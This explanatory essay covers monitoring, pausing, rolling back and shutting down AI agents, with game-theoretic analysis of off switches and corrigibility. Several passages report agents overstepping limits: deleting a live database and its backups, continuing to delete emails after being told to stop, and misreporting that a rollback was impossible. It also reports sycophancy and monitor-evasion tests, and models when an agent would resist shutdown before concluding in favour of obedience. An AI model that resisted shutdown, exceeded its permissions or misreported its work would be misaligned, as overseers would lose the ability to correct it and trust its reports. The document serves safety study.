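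Cursor, an AI code editor from another company, works in a similar way. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at all. If each block had ended the chat, more than half of the chats with 20 reviewed actions would have stopped early. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many blocks were correct.

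Blocking a command before it runs can also prevent damage that stopping the agent later could not repair. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down other people's programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

### How carefully do people check?

Coding agents used to stop and ask the user before running a risky command, and many still do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, compared with 93% in the company's earlier figures. They reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they do scrutinise proposals that seem worth their time.

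Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

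The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue. Besides taking a few seconds to answer, each needless request therefore makes the person less likely to notice the one that matters.

The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been more careless than people working on their own projects. But the gap is so large that, to match auto mode, programmers would have to be several times as careful with their own code as the testers were.

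The study tested only dangerous commands, which is a bigger limitation, because a monitor that blocked every command would have caught 100% of them. Auto mode's false block rate of 0.4% shows that it was nowhere near that, but the rate comes from an earlier test, and Anthropic has since made the monitor stricter in some ways. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, sees at least one block in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but most of those blocks could have been mistakes.

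Anthropic sells the product it was testing and decided which results to publish. It also hired two outside groups. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks and found that the monitor missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it missed 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in the second test, so the monitor probably hadn't just learned to recognise the old ones.

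The other group, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the permission checks turned off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Neither result shows how often the monitor interrupts harmless work.

I think the evidence is strong enough to prefer auto mode to a tired person clicking "approve", but not to a careful person checking a few important commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

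### Pausing a session or a training run

Checking one command at a time can miss a problem that becomes visible only over many steps. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods, after the model took actions that users hadn't wanted. Before restoring limited access, the company built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

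A pause does less damage than ending the session because the model can resume where it stopped. The remaining harm is mostly delay, so it depends on how quickly someone responds. If the monitor pauses the online shop's agent at 11 p.m. and its user doesn't see the alert until 8 a.m., the customer records could stay locked for nine hours. A company that lets agents work overnight on shared systems therefore needs someone on call.

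The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to reduce needless interruptions. When it replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and reviewers judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, which matters because of approval fatigue. A user who has resumed ten sessions after false alarms will probably look less carefully at the eleventh.

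OpenAI also paused parts of its model training in 2026. After a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August.

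Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that the pause didn't cover all research, training or products, and smaller training runs continued.

Training is easier to halt safely than most agents' work. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if they save one every hour, an abrupt stop loses at most an hour's progress. Few people outside the company depend on a half-trained model. But OpenAI says that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays", and some of the paused work was safety research, which it moved to the more secure systems first.

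The monitoring that might make future pauses shorter or rarer also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. The company expects staff to pause that activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

That rule allows a quick check but makes a pause the default when the check is inconclusive. It's reasonable if a real breach would be very expensive. Suppose a pause costs $1 million in idle computers and delays, and prevents $50 million of damage if the alarm is true. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being true, so staff who are 90% sure it's false should still pause. For an alarm about a minor mistake in a test, the same rule would waste a lot of money.

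### Choosing the moment to stop

The designer of an agent's task can mark its safe points in advance, so that a halt normally takes effect at the next one. The online shop's agent could move its records in batches of 100, and unlock each batch before starting on the next. A halt would affect at most 100 customers' records, and the agent would never be far from a safe point. The shop would also need to keep track of which database held each record, but being able to stop the agent is worth that small amount of extra work.

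Waiting for a safe point gives a dangerous agent more time to do damage. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, d the damage a dangerous agent does each minute, w the number of minutes until the next safe point, and S the extra damage from stopping now instead of there. An immediate stop is better when

p × d × w > S

If stopping the shop's agent in the middle of its work does $2,000 of extra damage, the answer depends on the speed of the danger and the distance to the next safe point:

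| Damage per minute if the alarm is true | Safe point 1 minute away | Safe point 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Wait | Wait |
| $1,000 | Wait | Stop now if p is above 20% |
| $10,000 | Stop now if p is above 20% | Stop now if p is above 2% |

Often only one command in a run is dangerous, and holding it back prevents as much damage as stopping the whole run would, with much less disruption. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before its always-on agents, called Dots, act. The same idea would have helped in the Cruise crash, where the car needed to hold back one movement until a person had looked at the video.

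When an agent stops, someone has to take over, and that person needs to know what the agent has finished, what it has left half done, which locks it still holds and what will go wrong if nobody acts. The San Francisco dispatchers who waited on Waymo's hotline had no quick way to get a car moved, and firefighters had to move some of the cars themselves. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo and city officials agreed at a later hearing that companies rely too much on emergency workers to move stopped cars. Companies should plan for many agents stopping at once, because a single outage or faulty monitor can halt all of them.

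An immediate full stop is still right when the agent is doing damage quickly and stopping halfway does little extra harm. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk and carried on after she told it to stop. Stopping it at any point would have spared the remaining emails, so there was no reason to wait for a safe point. She needed a way to cut off the agent's access that didn't depend on it following her instructions.

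Even an instant stop can come too late. Lambert also recounts a company founder's report that a coding agent deleted his firm's entire live database and its backups with a single command. Once the agent had sent that command, stopping it couldn't have saved the data.

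## How much of what an AI agent did can be undone?

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then wrote that a rollback, a return to an earlier recorded state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. The agent was wrong, as Lemkin posted, according to LatestLY: "The rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.

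When an agent has just made a serious mistake, its claims about whether the damage can be repaired are unreliable. Replit's own guide described the rollback feature Lemkin needed. As The Stack points out, this feature returns the whole project to a checkpoint, "discarding all changes made after that point", including the user's own edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI. A rollback can therefore restore a database but also delete good work and part of the record of what went wrong.

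### Snapshots, transactions, logs and sagas

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Snapshot software pauses the running programs, records their memory and files, and lets them continue. It can save time by storing only what has changed since the last snapshot. A rollback stops the programs and restores the recorded state. This works for anything inside the machine, but rolling back a laptop can't undo changes to an airline's booking system.

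A database can discard an unfinished transaction. But a transaction that stays open for an hour can keep other people from using the same records for that long, so transactions suit short jobs better than long ones.

A log lists every change in order, often with the old and new values. If someone deletes a table at 3:12 p.m., an engineer can restore that morning's snapshot and replay the log up to 3:11. Replaying is dangerous if the log includes actions in the outside world, because the system might pay a bill or send an email again. The system should reuse the recorded results of those actions instead of repeating them.

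*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes running a long job as a saga, a series of short transactions that commit one after another. Each transaction has a compensating action, a new action that offsets the original. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first. Other users don't have to wait for the whole job to finish, but they can see and use the results of early steps before the system reverses them.

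### One job, four kinds of leftovers

Suppose an AI agent at a consulting firm arranges a visit to a client. It enters the date in a shared database, books a flight, publishes the agenda on the firm's website and emails the client. Then somebody notices that the agent chose the wrong week and that its email included an internal note with the lowest fee the firm would accept.

| Step | How to reverse it | What is left afterwards | Result |
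|---|---|---|---|
| Change the database | Restore the old date | Nothing, if nobody has used the new one | Erased |
| Book a flight | Cancel it | A cancellation fee | Compensated |
| Publish the agenda | Take it down and post a correction | Copies that people have saved | Compensated |
| Email the client | Send an apology | The client knows the lowest fee | Neither |

How much of a step can be undone depends on what it contained as well as on the tool the agent used. If the email had only given the wrong date, a correction would have compensated for it. It also depends on timing, since the database change can no longer be erased once a colleague has read the date and cancelled a holiday.

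The firm could have avoided the worst of this by making the agent do the irreversible step last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this for a very similar job. The software lets the agent make reservations immediately, since it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email until the rest of the job is settled. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test, it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have.

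That result assumes that somebody has labelled each tool correctly. If a programmer wrongly marks email as reversible, the software sends it immediately. The software also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together, because the second may fail after the first has succeeded.

### What recovery systems for agents have achieved

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for building undo into agents. It argued that people can judge an action's result more easily than the code that produces it, so an agent should often act first and let the user reverse the action afterwards. The software asks a language model to write an undo command for each action, and can test the action and its undo command on a small copy of the database or files. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, the software limits which accounts the agent can use. The paper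 did not report how often the undo commands worked.

The argument for reviewing an agent's results instead of approving each action looks stronger now that Anthropic has found that users approve more than nine in ten permission requests. But review has the same weakness if people stop looking at the results, and it comes too late to keep the fee from leaking.

In *SagaLLM* (2025), Edward Chang and Longling Geng applied sagas to groups of agents. Their system records which actions depended on which others and uses that record to order the compensating actions. In the consulting example, before the firm writes to the client with a new date, it should find out whether it can move the flight.

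In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined snapshots of an agent's machine with compensating actions for outside services. Before the agent changes a remote database, their software saves the affected rows. On a rollback, it restores those rows in reverse order, then the local files and programs, so that the agent's report still matches the database.

This made nine system administration tasks take about 1% longer and 50 database tasks 3% longer. Ordinary full snapshots made the administration tasks take 20% longer. However, Guo and colleagues built the remote undo only for SQL databases, and their software blocks changes to remote services that it can't reverse. The tests also measured only the added time, not how often undoing actions repaired a real mistake.

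*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested letting an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it got stuck, with a note about what it had tried. On 82 long engineering tasks, the success rate rose from 62% to 88%. The paper also compared two ways of continuing each of 50 runs that had already failed. Agents that could go back finished 30% of them, and agents that could only carry on finished 8%.

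A partial rollback was worse than none. Agents whose memory was restored but whose files were not succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 62% for agents that never went back. Their restored memory presumably described files that had since changed. The tests also gave agents more help than they usually get, because after each attempt the software reported the first requirement they had missed.

Agents do worse when the trouble is outside their own machine. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) cut the connection just after a service had carried out an agent's request, so the agent never received the confirmation. Two small open models that normally completed 84% of the jobs recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. When the software tried again, it duplicated the action, such as a payment, in 53% of trials. Two newer commercial models recovered even less often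 when they retried this way, in about 21% of cases.

The best remedy was to have every service recognise and ignore repeated requests, which let the commercial models recover in 97% of cases. Telling agents to be careful is unlikely to help nearly as much, but this remedy requires the cooperation of the airline or bank that runs the service. When Sah and colleagues instead interrupted four jobs partway through a change, three of the four recovery methods they tried never worked. The fourth, which checks the state of the service before retrying, worked in 26% of cases.

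Simple recovery methods sometimes do about as well as elaborate ones. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of an agent's actions fail in simulated customer service jobs. Their software finished 17 of 30 jobs cleanly, and a plain system of checkpoints and replay finished 16. Most other methods finished no more than two. A firm whose agent does nothing irreversible may need only checkpoints.

### Why going back often isn't enough

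Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

An AI model made these judgements and no person checked them, so the numbers are rough. They may also overstate how much of what agents do at work can be undone, because in almost all of the runs the agent never touched a system that anyone else used, so it sent no emails and booked no flights.

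Someone who rolls an agent back after an alarm should change something before restarting it, for example by correcting the instructions, removing a permission or adding a note about the failed attempt. Zhuang and colleagues found that leaving out the note cut the success rate from 88% to 51%.

### How a rollback does harm

Undoing an agent's actions can discard good work. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue image files, including six deliberately broken ones. It used a wrong setting that overwrote the broken files. One method sent the agent back to the beginning after each failure, which recovered the files but discarded the finished repairs. That agent restarted 26 times and never completed the task. An agent that went back only to just before the cataloguing kept its repairs and finished.

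Undoing an agent's changes can also erase other people's work. Suppose an agent wrongly raises a price from $10 to $12, and a colleague later corrects it to $11. A rollback that restores the old value puts the price back to $10 and silently deletes the correction. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem in their system by assuming that nobody else changes the same data. A safer rule is to restore a value only if it is still the one the agent wrote, and to ask a person about the rest.

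A rollback can also leave a system's records in conflict with those of outsiders. In the example of the online shop whose agent moved 10,000 customer records, the move might go well and customers might then place 300 orders. If a false alarm made the shop return to the snapshot from before the move, it would lose its record of those orders, but it would already have charged the customers' cards. A rollback can also erase an agent's record of what it has already done. Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis in which restoring an agent led to a double payment.

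A rollback may remove evidence that investigators need. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the altered files and the agent's commands may be the only evidence of how it happened, and the rollback could restore the same weakness without the shop knowing. The simplest protection is to take a new snapshot before the rollback and keep the logs somewhere it doesn't reach. The snapshot also makes the rollback reversible, so the shop can recover the 300 orders if the alarm turns out to be false.

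Backups need protection from the agent as well. The company founder whose agent deleted his firm's database lost the backups to the same command. An agent should be able to create a snapshot but not delete one. According to Fortune, Replit began separating its agent's development databases from live ones after Lemkin's case. This separation prevents this kind of damage instead of repairing it.

### Rolling back a model that millions of people use

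Companies can also roll back the model itself. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

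This was a sensible graded response, though the second step was possible only because OpenAI still had the old model ready to run. If the alarm had been false, users would have lost a few days of improvements, so H was small. But the rollback couldn't undo the effects of earlier conversations. If someone had quit a job because the chatbot praised a bad business plan, restoring the old model wouldn't have given them the job back.

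OpenAI could have acted with less disruption before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because other tests and a trial with users looked good. Delaying the update by a week would have done little harm and would also have protected the people who used it after its release.

The previous version of a model isn't always safer. If an update introduced a problem but also fixed a flaw that helped people get dangerous instructions, rolling it back restores that flaw. The company then has to compare two known problems, and it may be better to change only the model's standing instructions.

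### How often to make a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints take time, and rare ones mean losing more work after a rollback. The engineer John Young worked out the best compromise in 1974. Let C be the time it takes to make a checkpoint, M the average time between rollbacks, and T the time between checkpoints. Making checkpoints takes up a share C/T of the working time. Each rollback loses half an interval on average, which is a share T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two are equal, so

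T = √(2CM)

In *DeltaBox* (2026), Yunpeng Dong and colleagues measured about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds per checkpoint for two existing systems that run agents in isolation, and they aim to cut this to milliseconds. The table gives the best interval for several speeds:

| Time to make a checkpoint | One rollback per 10 hours of work | One rollback per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 27 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
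| 1 second | 4.5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1 minute | 35 minutes | 6 hours |

Rollbacks after false alarms count towards M, so a monitor that often raises false alarms calls for more frequent checkpoints. Adding one just before any risky command also makes sense, whatever the formula gives. If the software can make a checkpoint while the agent waits for its language model, as Guo and colleagues' often can, it may as well make one after every action.

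Young's formula assumes that someone notices the problem immediately. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and its effect showed up after another two-thirds of the run. In a ten-hour job, that is a delay of nearly seven hours, and every checkpoint made during it contains the error. Making checkpoints every 4.5 minutes instead of every 45 would save only about 20 minutes out of seven hours of lost work. Noticing errors sooner would help the user far more, and keeping some old checkpoints as well as the latest ones would let the user return to a point before the error.

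### Cheap reversal and the action threshold

A rollback costs the user the same whether the alarm is true or false, so its action threshold is that cost divided by the average damage it averts when the alarm is true. Suppose a misbehaving agent does $1,000 of damage that a rollback can repair. The last column is based on Wang and colleagues' estimate that a rollback is enough in 35 of 95 cases, or about 37%.

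| What the rollback costs | Threshold if it always works | Threshold if it works 37% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A day's work ($400) | 40% | None |
| Five minutes' work ($4) | 0.4% | 1% |
| Five minutes' work and a $100 flight cancellation fee | 10% | 28% |

If the only backup is from yesterday, the user should investigate before acting on most alarms. If there is a checkpoint from five minutes ago, rolling back is worthwhile even when 98 alarms in 100 are false. But one cancelled flight raises the threshold for rolling back more than twentyfold, so the harm from a rollback can depend mostly on the few steps that affect things outside the machine.

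When an agent's action is hard to undo, a short delay beforehand is often cheaper than repairing the damage. If holding an email for ten minutes costs 10 cents, and a review in that time would prevent a $500 mistake, the delay is worthwhile when more than one email in 5,000 contains such a mistake. The same delay could be too costly for a bank's warning to a customer about a fraud in progress, because the thief may empty the account in those ten minutes.

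## What is an off switch worth when the person using it makes mistakes?

Safe stopping points and rollbacks only help if an agent lets people stop it. An agent trying to finish a task has a reason to resist, because it can't finish once somebody switches it off. People also stop agents by mistake, and a badly timed halt does damage. An agent could therefore calculate, sometimes correctly, that it would do more good by ignoring the switch.

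### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can take an action immediately (for instance, after disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth some amount U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero.

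The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure of U, the action's value to the human, which the human knows. A human who never errs allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting for that decision gives the robot every good outcome without the bad ones, so it is never worse than the robot's other options, however confident the robot is. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The human's decision is valuable to the robot in the same way that reviewing an alarm is valuable to a company.

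A robot that is certain about U, the value of its action to the human, learns nothing by waiting for the human's decision, so any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake gives it a reason to bypass them. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

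The result weakens as the human makes more mistakes. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. S measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action when it is worth slightly more. If the human pressed the switch at random, S would be zero and waiting for the human's decision could only do harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

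### A worked example

Suppose continuing a task is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. If an agent continues without asking, the average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it first asks a person who never makes mistakes, she stops only the bad runs, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Now suppose she errs with probability e, whether the run is good or bad. Asking is then worth

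0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so it is worth asking even a person who is wrong four times in ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't include a separate penalty for stopping, but the example can be extended to add one. Suppose each stop loses 5 units, right or wrong, because somebody has to clean up a half-finished job. The person stops a share 0.2 + 0.6e of all runs, so the average loss is 1 + 3e units per run. Asking is now worth 7 − 17e, and the limit falls to 5/17, or about 0.29.

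The harm done by stopping can give the agent a reason to avoid asking only if the person also makes mistakes, above all false stops. A person who never errs would take that harm into account and press the switch only if continuing would do more than 5 units of harm. If f is the chance that a fallible person stops a good run and m is the chance that she misses a bad one, asking is worth 7 − 12f − 5m. Lowering f by one percentage point therefore adds 2.4 times as much value as lowering m by the same amount.

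The limit also depends on how confident the agent is. The table shows the highest error rate at which asking is still worthwhile:

| Agent's estimate that continuing is good | Stops are free | Each stop costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43% | 29% |
| 90% | 25% | 16% |
| 99% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

An agent that is 99.9% confident in its decision would bypass a person who is right 99 times in 100. This is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified, but dangerous if the agent is overconfident.

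### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an AI assistant called Rob deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. Her answer could mislead Rob because of a bad microphone, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she likes.

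If Rob could learn from Alice's answer without having to defer to it, hearing it couldn't make his decision worse. But if 2% of her answers were misleading, he would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent could therefore ask for people's opinions every time without ever letting them change its decision.

The off-switch game was supposed to keep people safe even if designers can't specify exactly what people want. Neth objects that such designers probably can't give an agent the right starting beliefs about what people want either. If people can make mistakes, those beliefs determine whether the agent accepts being switched off. Some agents might also not value information at all. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading.

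*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that the original result can also fail if the game is repeated or if asking has a cost. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game.)

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

An agent can have a reason to bypass even a person who always reasons correctly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

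| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75.

The obvious remedy is for the agent to tell the user which code it has. She could then avoid both bad combinations, and the average would be 2 even though the agent always asked. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can tell the person everything it has observed never needs to bypass them.

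A partial remedy, such as showing the user more information, can make the agent defer to her less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the user sees only the first digit, the agent should always ask before running code. If she sees the full number, the best strategy is for the agent to run one kind of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the payoffs include everything people care about, such as staying in control.

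### Learning when to ask

It isn't practical for an AI agent to ask about every step, since people who have to approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how an agent and a person could learn to save oversight for risky steps. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks, and the person either trusts or oversees it. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing.

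Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting alone at a step instead of asking, the person is no worse off. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the agent and the person the same score, with penalties for requests, oversight and unsafe actions. The result is then true almost by definition, because anything that raises the agent's score also raises the person's. Making a real agent's goals match that score is the hard part.

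They also trained two versions of a language model, one to act as the agent and one to stand in for the person, on 114 scenarios in which a user's instructions were dangerously vague. On 30 new scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. But they designed the scenarios so that oversight always prevented the unsafe action. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn when to ask a reliable overseer, but not how it would treat an overseer who often presses the switch by mistake.

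Stopping had a downside in these scenarios too. In one, about giving guests access to a smart lock, completing the task earned 30 points and halting it earned 6. Overman and Bayati's guarantee that oversight won't greatly reduce performance covers shutdowns only if stopping is nearly as good as continuing.

### When the agent's own model is wrong

All these calculations rely on the agent's estimates of what people want and how often they err. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when those estimates are wrong. In the paper's setup, a person gives a robot orders, and the robot infers her preferences from them. If she sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is right, acting on the inferred preferences is at least as good as following every order, though the robot can do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

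In simulations, robots whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose model included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should follow its first few orders regardless and check whether they fit its model. If they don't, it should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

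Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that a programming error could defeat this check too. If the software treats two different actions as the same, the robot will seem to predict every order correctly and then carry out the wrong action.

Carey's main example is a robot with a 10% chance of having a reversed sign in its goal. In half of those cases, it takes an action that leaves people 50 units worse off, while they can never gain more than 2 from a run. Telling the robot to shut down doesn't help, because it still calculates that the harmful action is best. If separate code forces it to shut down on command, people can gain an average of 0.9 units per run instead of losing.

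### The case for accepting every stop

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Under this definition, the system should cooperate even if its creators are wrong to intervene.

The main argument for building agents this way is that people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong inside the agent, and the same fault can distort its estimate of how often people err. An agent with the wrong goal will judge its bad runs to be good, and each time someone stops one, it will count another human mistake. If it may resist once its estimate of the human error rate passes 29%, it will eventually conclude that it may resist, and the agents that most need stopping will reach that conclusion soonest.

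In the worked example, a person errs 40% of the time and each stop does 5 units of harm. A sound agent does 2 units of good by ignoring her and only 0.2 by accepting her decisions. But if a few agents are faulty, can't tell that they are, and each do 1,000 units of harm unless stopped, she prevents about 597 units of harm per faulty agent, as long as they obey her. Accepting every stop is therefore the better rule if more than about one agent in 330 is faulty. A sound agent can't make an exception for itself, because a faulty one would do the same calculation and reach the same answer.

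If a faulty agent could do only 30 units of harm, more than about one agent in nine would have to be faulty for asking first to be worthwhile. People might reasonably let such an agent work without asking, but they can still keep a working off switch. In the off-switch game, "acting without asking" covers both working unsupervised and disabling the switch, which makes resisting shutdown look more useful than it is.

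It is difficult to build an agent that reliably accepts being stopped. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* requires the agent to shut down when somebody presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Carey shows how simple fixes fail. A large reward for shutting down makes a working robot shut itself down needlessly. Compensating the robot for whatever it loses by shutting down removes its reason to avoid the button, but the robot may still dismantle the button if the parts are useful.

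In other work, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer a good one-hour run to a bad one-hour run, but would have no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run. Spending money to disable the switch would be a waste, because the agent would have less money left whether its run lasted one hour or two. It might still take the switch apart for something useful, as in Carey's example.

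According to a podcast summary by Wilbin, Max Harms suggests making corrigibility the agent's only goal, because any second goal, such as curing cancer, gives the agent a reason to keep running. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the software is wrong. Unlike the other two ideas, the module doesn't require designers to get all the agent's goals right. But the agent must have no reason to remove or avoid the module.

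### Pressing the switch and obeying it

The person with the switch has to decide whether stopping the agent would do more good than harm. In the example where the stop itself does harm, stopping a good run loses 15 units and stopping a bad one saves 25. She should therefore stop the agent only if the probability that the run is bad is above 15/40, or 37.5%. If the stop itself did no harm, the threshold would be 25%, so the harm is a good reason to require more evidence before she presses the switch.

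The agent decides whether to comply after she presses the switch. If it complies only when it calculates that stopping is worthwhile, it is applying the threshold a second time and treating her press as an alarm about itself. When she errs 10% of the time, 69% of her presses are right, well above the 37.5% threshold. When she errs 29% of the time, the share falls to 37.5%, which is why 29% is the limit. The agent is a poor choice for this second review because the switch is meant to catch the agent's own mistakes.

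The agent may still know something the person doesn't, and it can tell her without resisting shutdown. The online shop's agent could report that 6,000 records have moved, that customers can't order until somebody removes the lock, and that the next safe point is 40 seconds away. She can then decide whether to wait. But the agent could also use such a report to talk her out of pressing the switch. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore describes corrigibility as following the overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The report may also be wrong, as when Replit's agent told its user that a rollback was impossible. The person at the switch should therefore be able to check the report against the logs, and the switch should work even if she ignores the report.

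### Are false stops ever a reason to resist?

People can reduce the harm from false stops without the agent resisting them. In the worked example, asking a person who errs 20% of the time is worth 3.6 units. Reducing the loss from each stop from 5 units to 1, perhaps by adding safe points, raises that to 4.9. Halving her error rate instead raises it to 5.3, and doing both raises it to 6.3.

A milder intervention may also give the agent less reason to resist. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy simulation in which a learner can disable the overseer who interrupts its rewards. When their own rewards were high enough, learners often disabled an overseer who stopped them but almost never disabled one who corrected them. The simulation is far simpler than a real agent, but the result is a reason to prefer correction over stopping when either would prevent the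 harm.

The best case for an AI system resisting its off switch is one where stopping would kill someone, such as a mistaken command to cut a driverless car's engine on a railway crossing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the usual argument for an off switch assumes that stopping won't create a greater hazard. That assumption fails here, but the designers can plan for this by making the switch bring the car to a stop beyond the crossing. The car is then still obeying the switch, because people chose what the switch does before anyone pressed it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly describes a corrigible system as one that doesn't prevent its shutdown when safe procedures for it are ready.

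Designers won't foresee every such case, so a sound agent that always obeys will sometimes do harm it could have prevented. Accepting that harm is reasonable while people can't reliably tell sound agents from faulty ones, at least for agents that could do great damage. If people learn to tell the two apart, they can let sound agents make more decisions alone, and those agents still won't need to resist being stopped.
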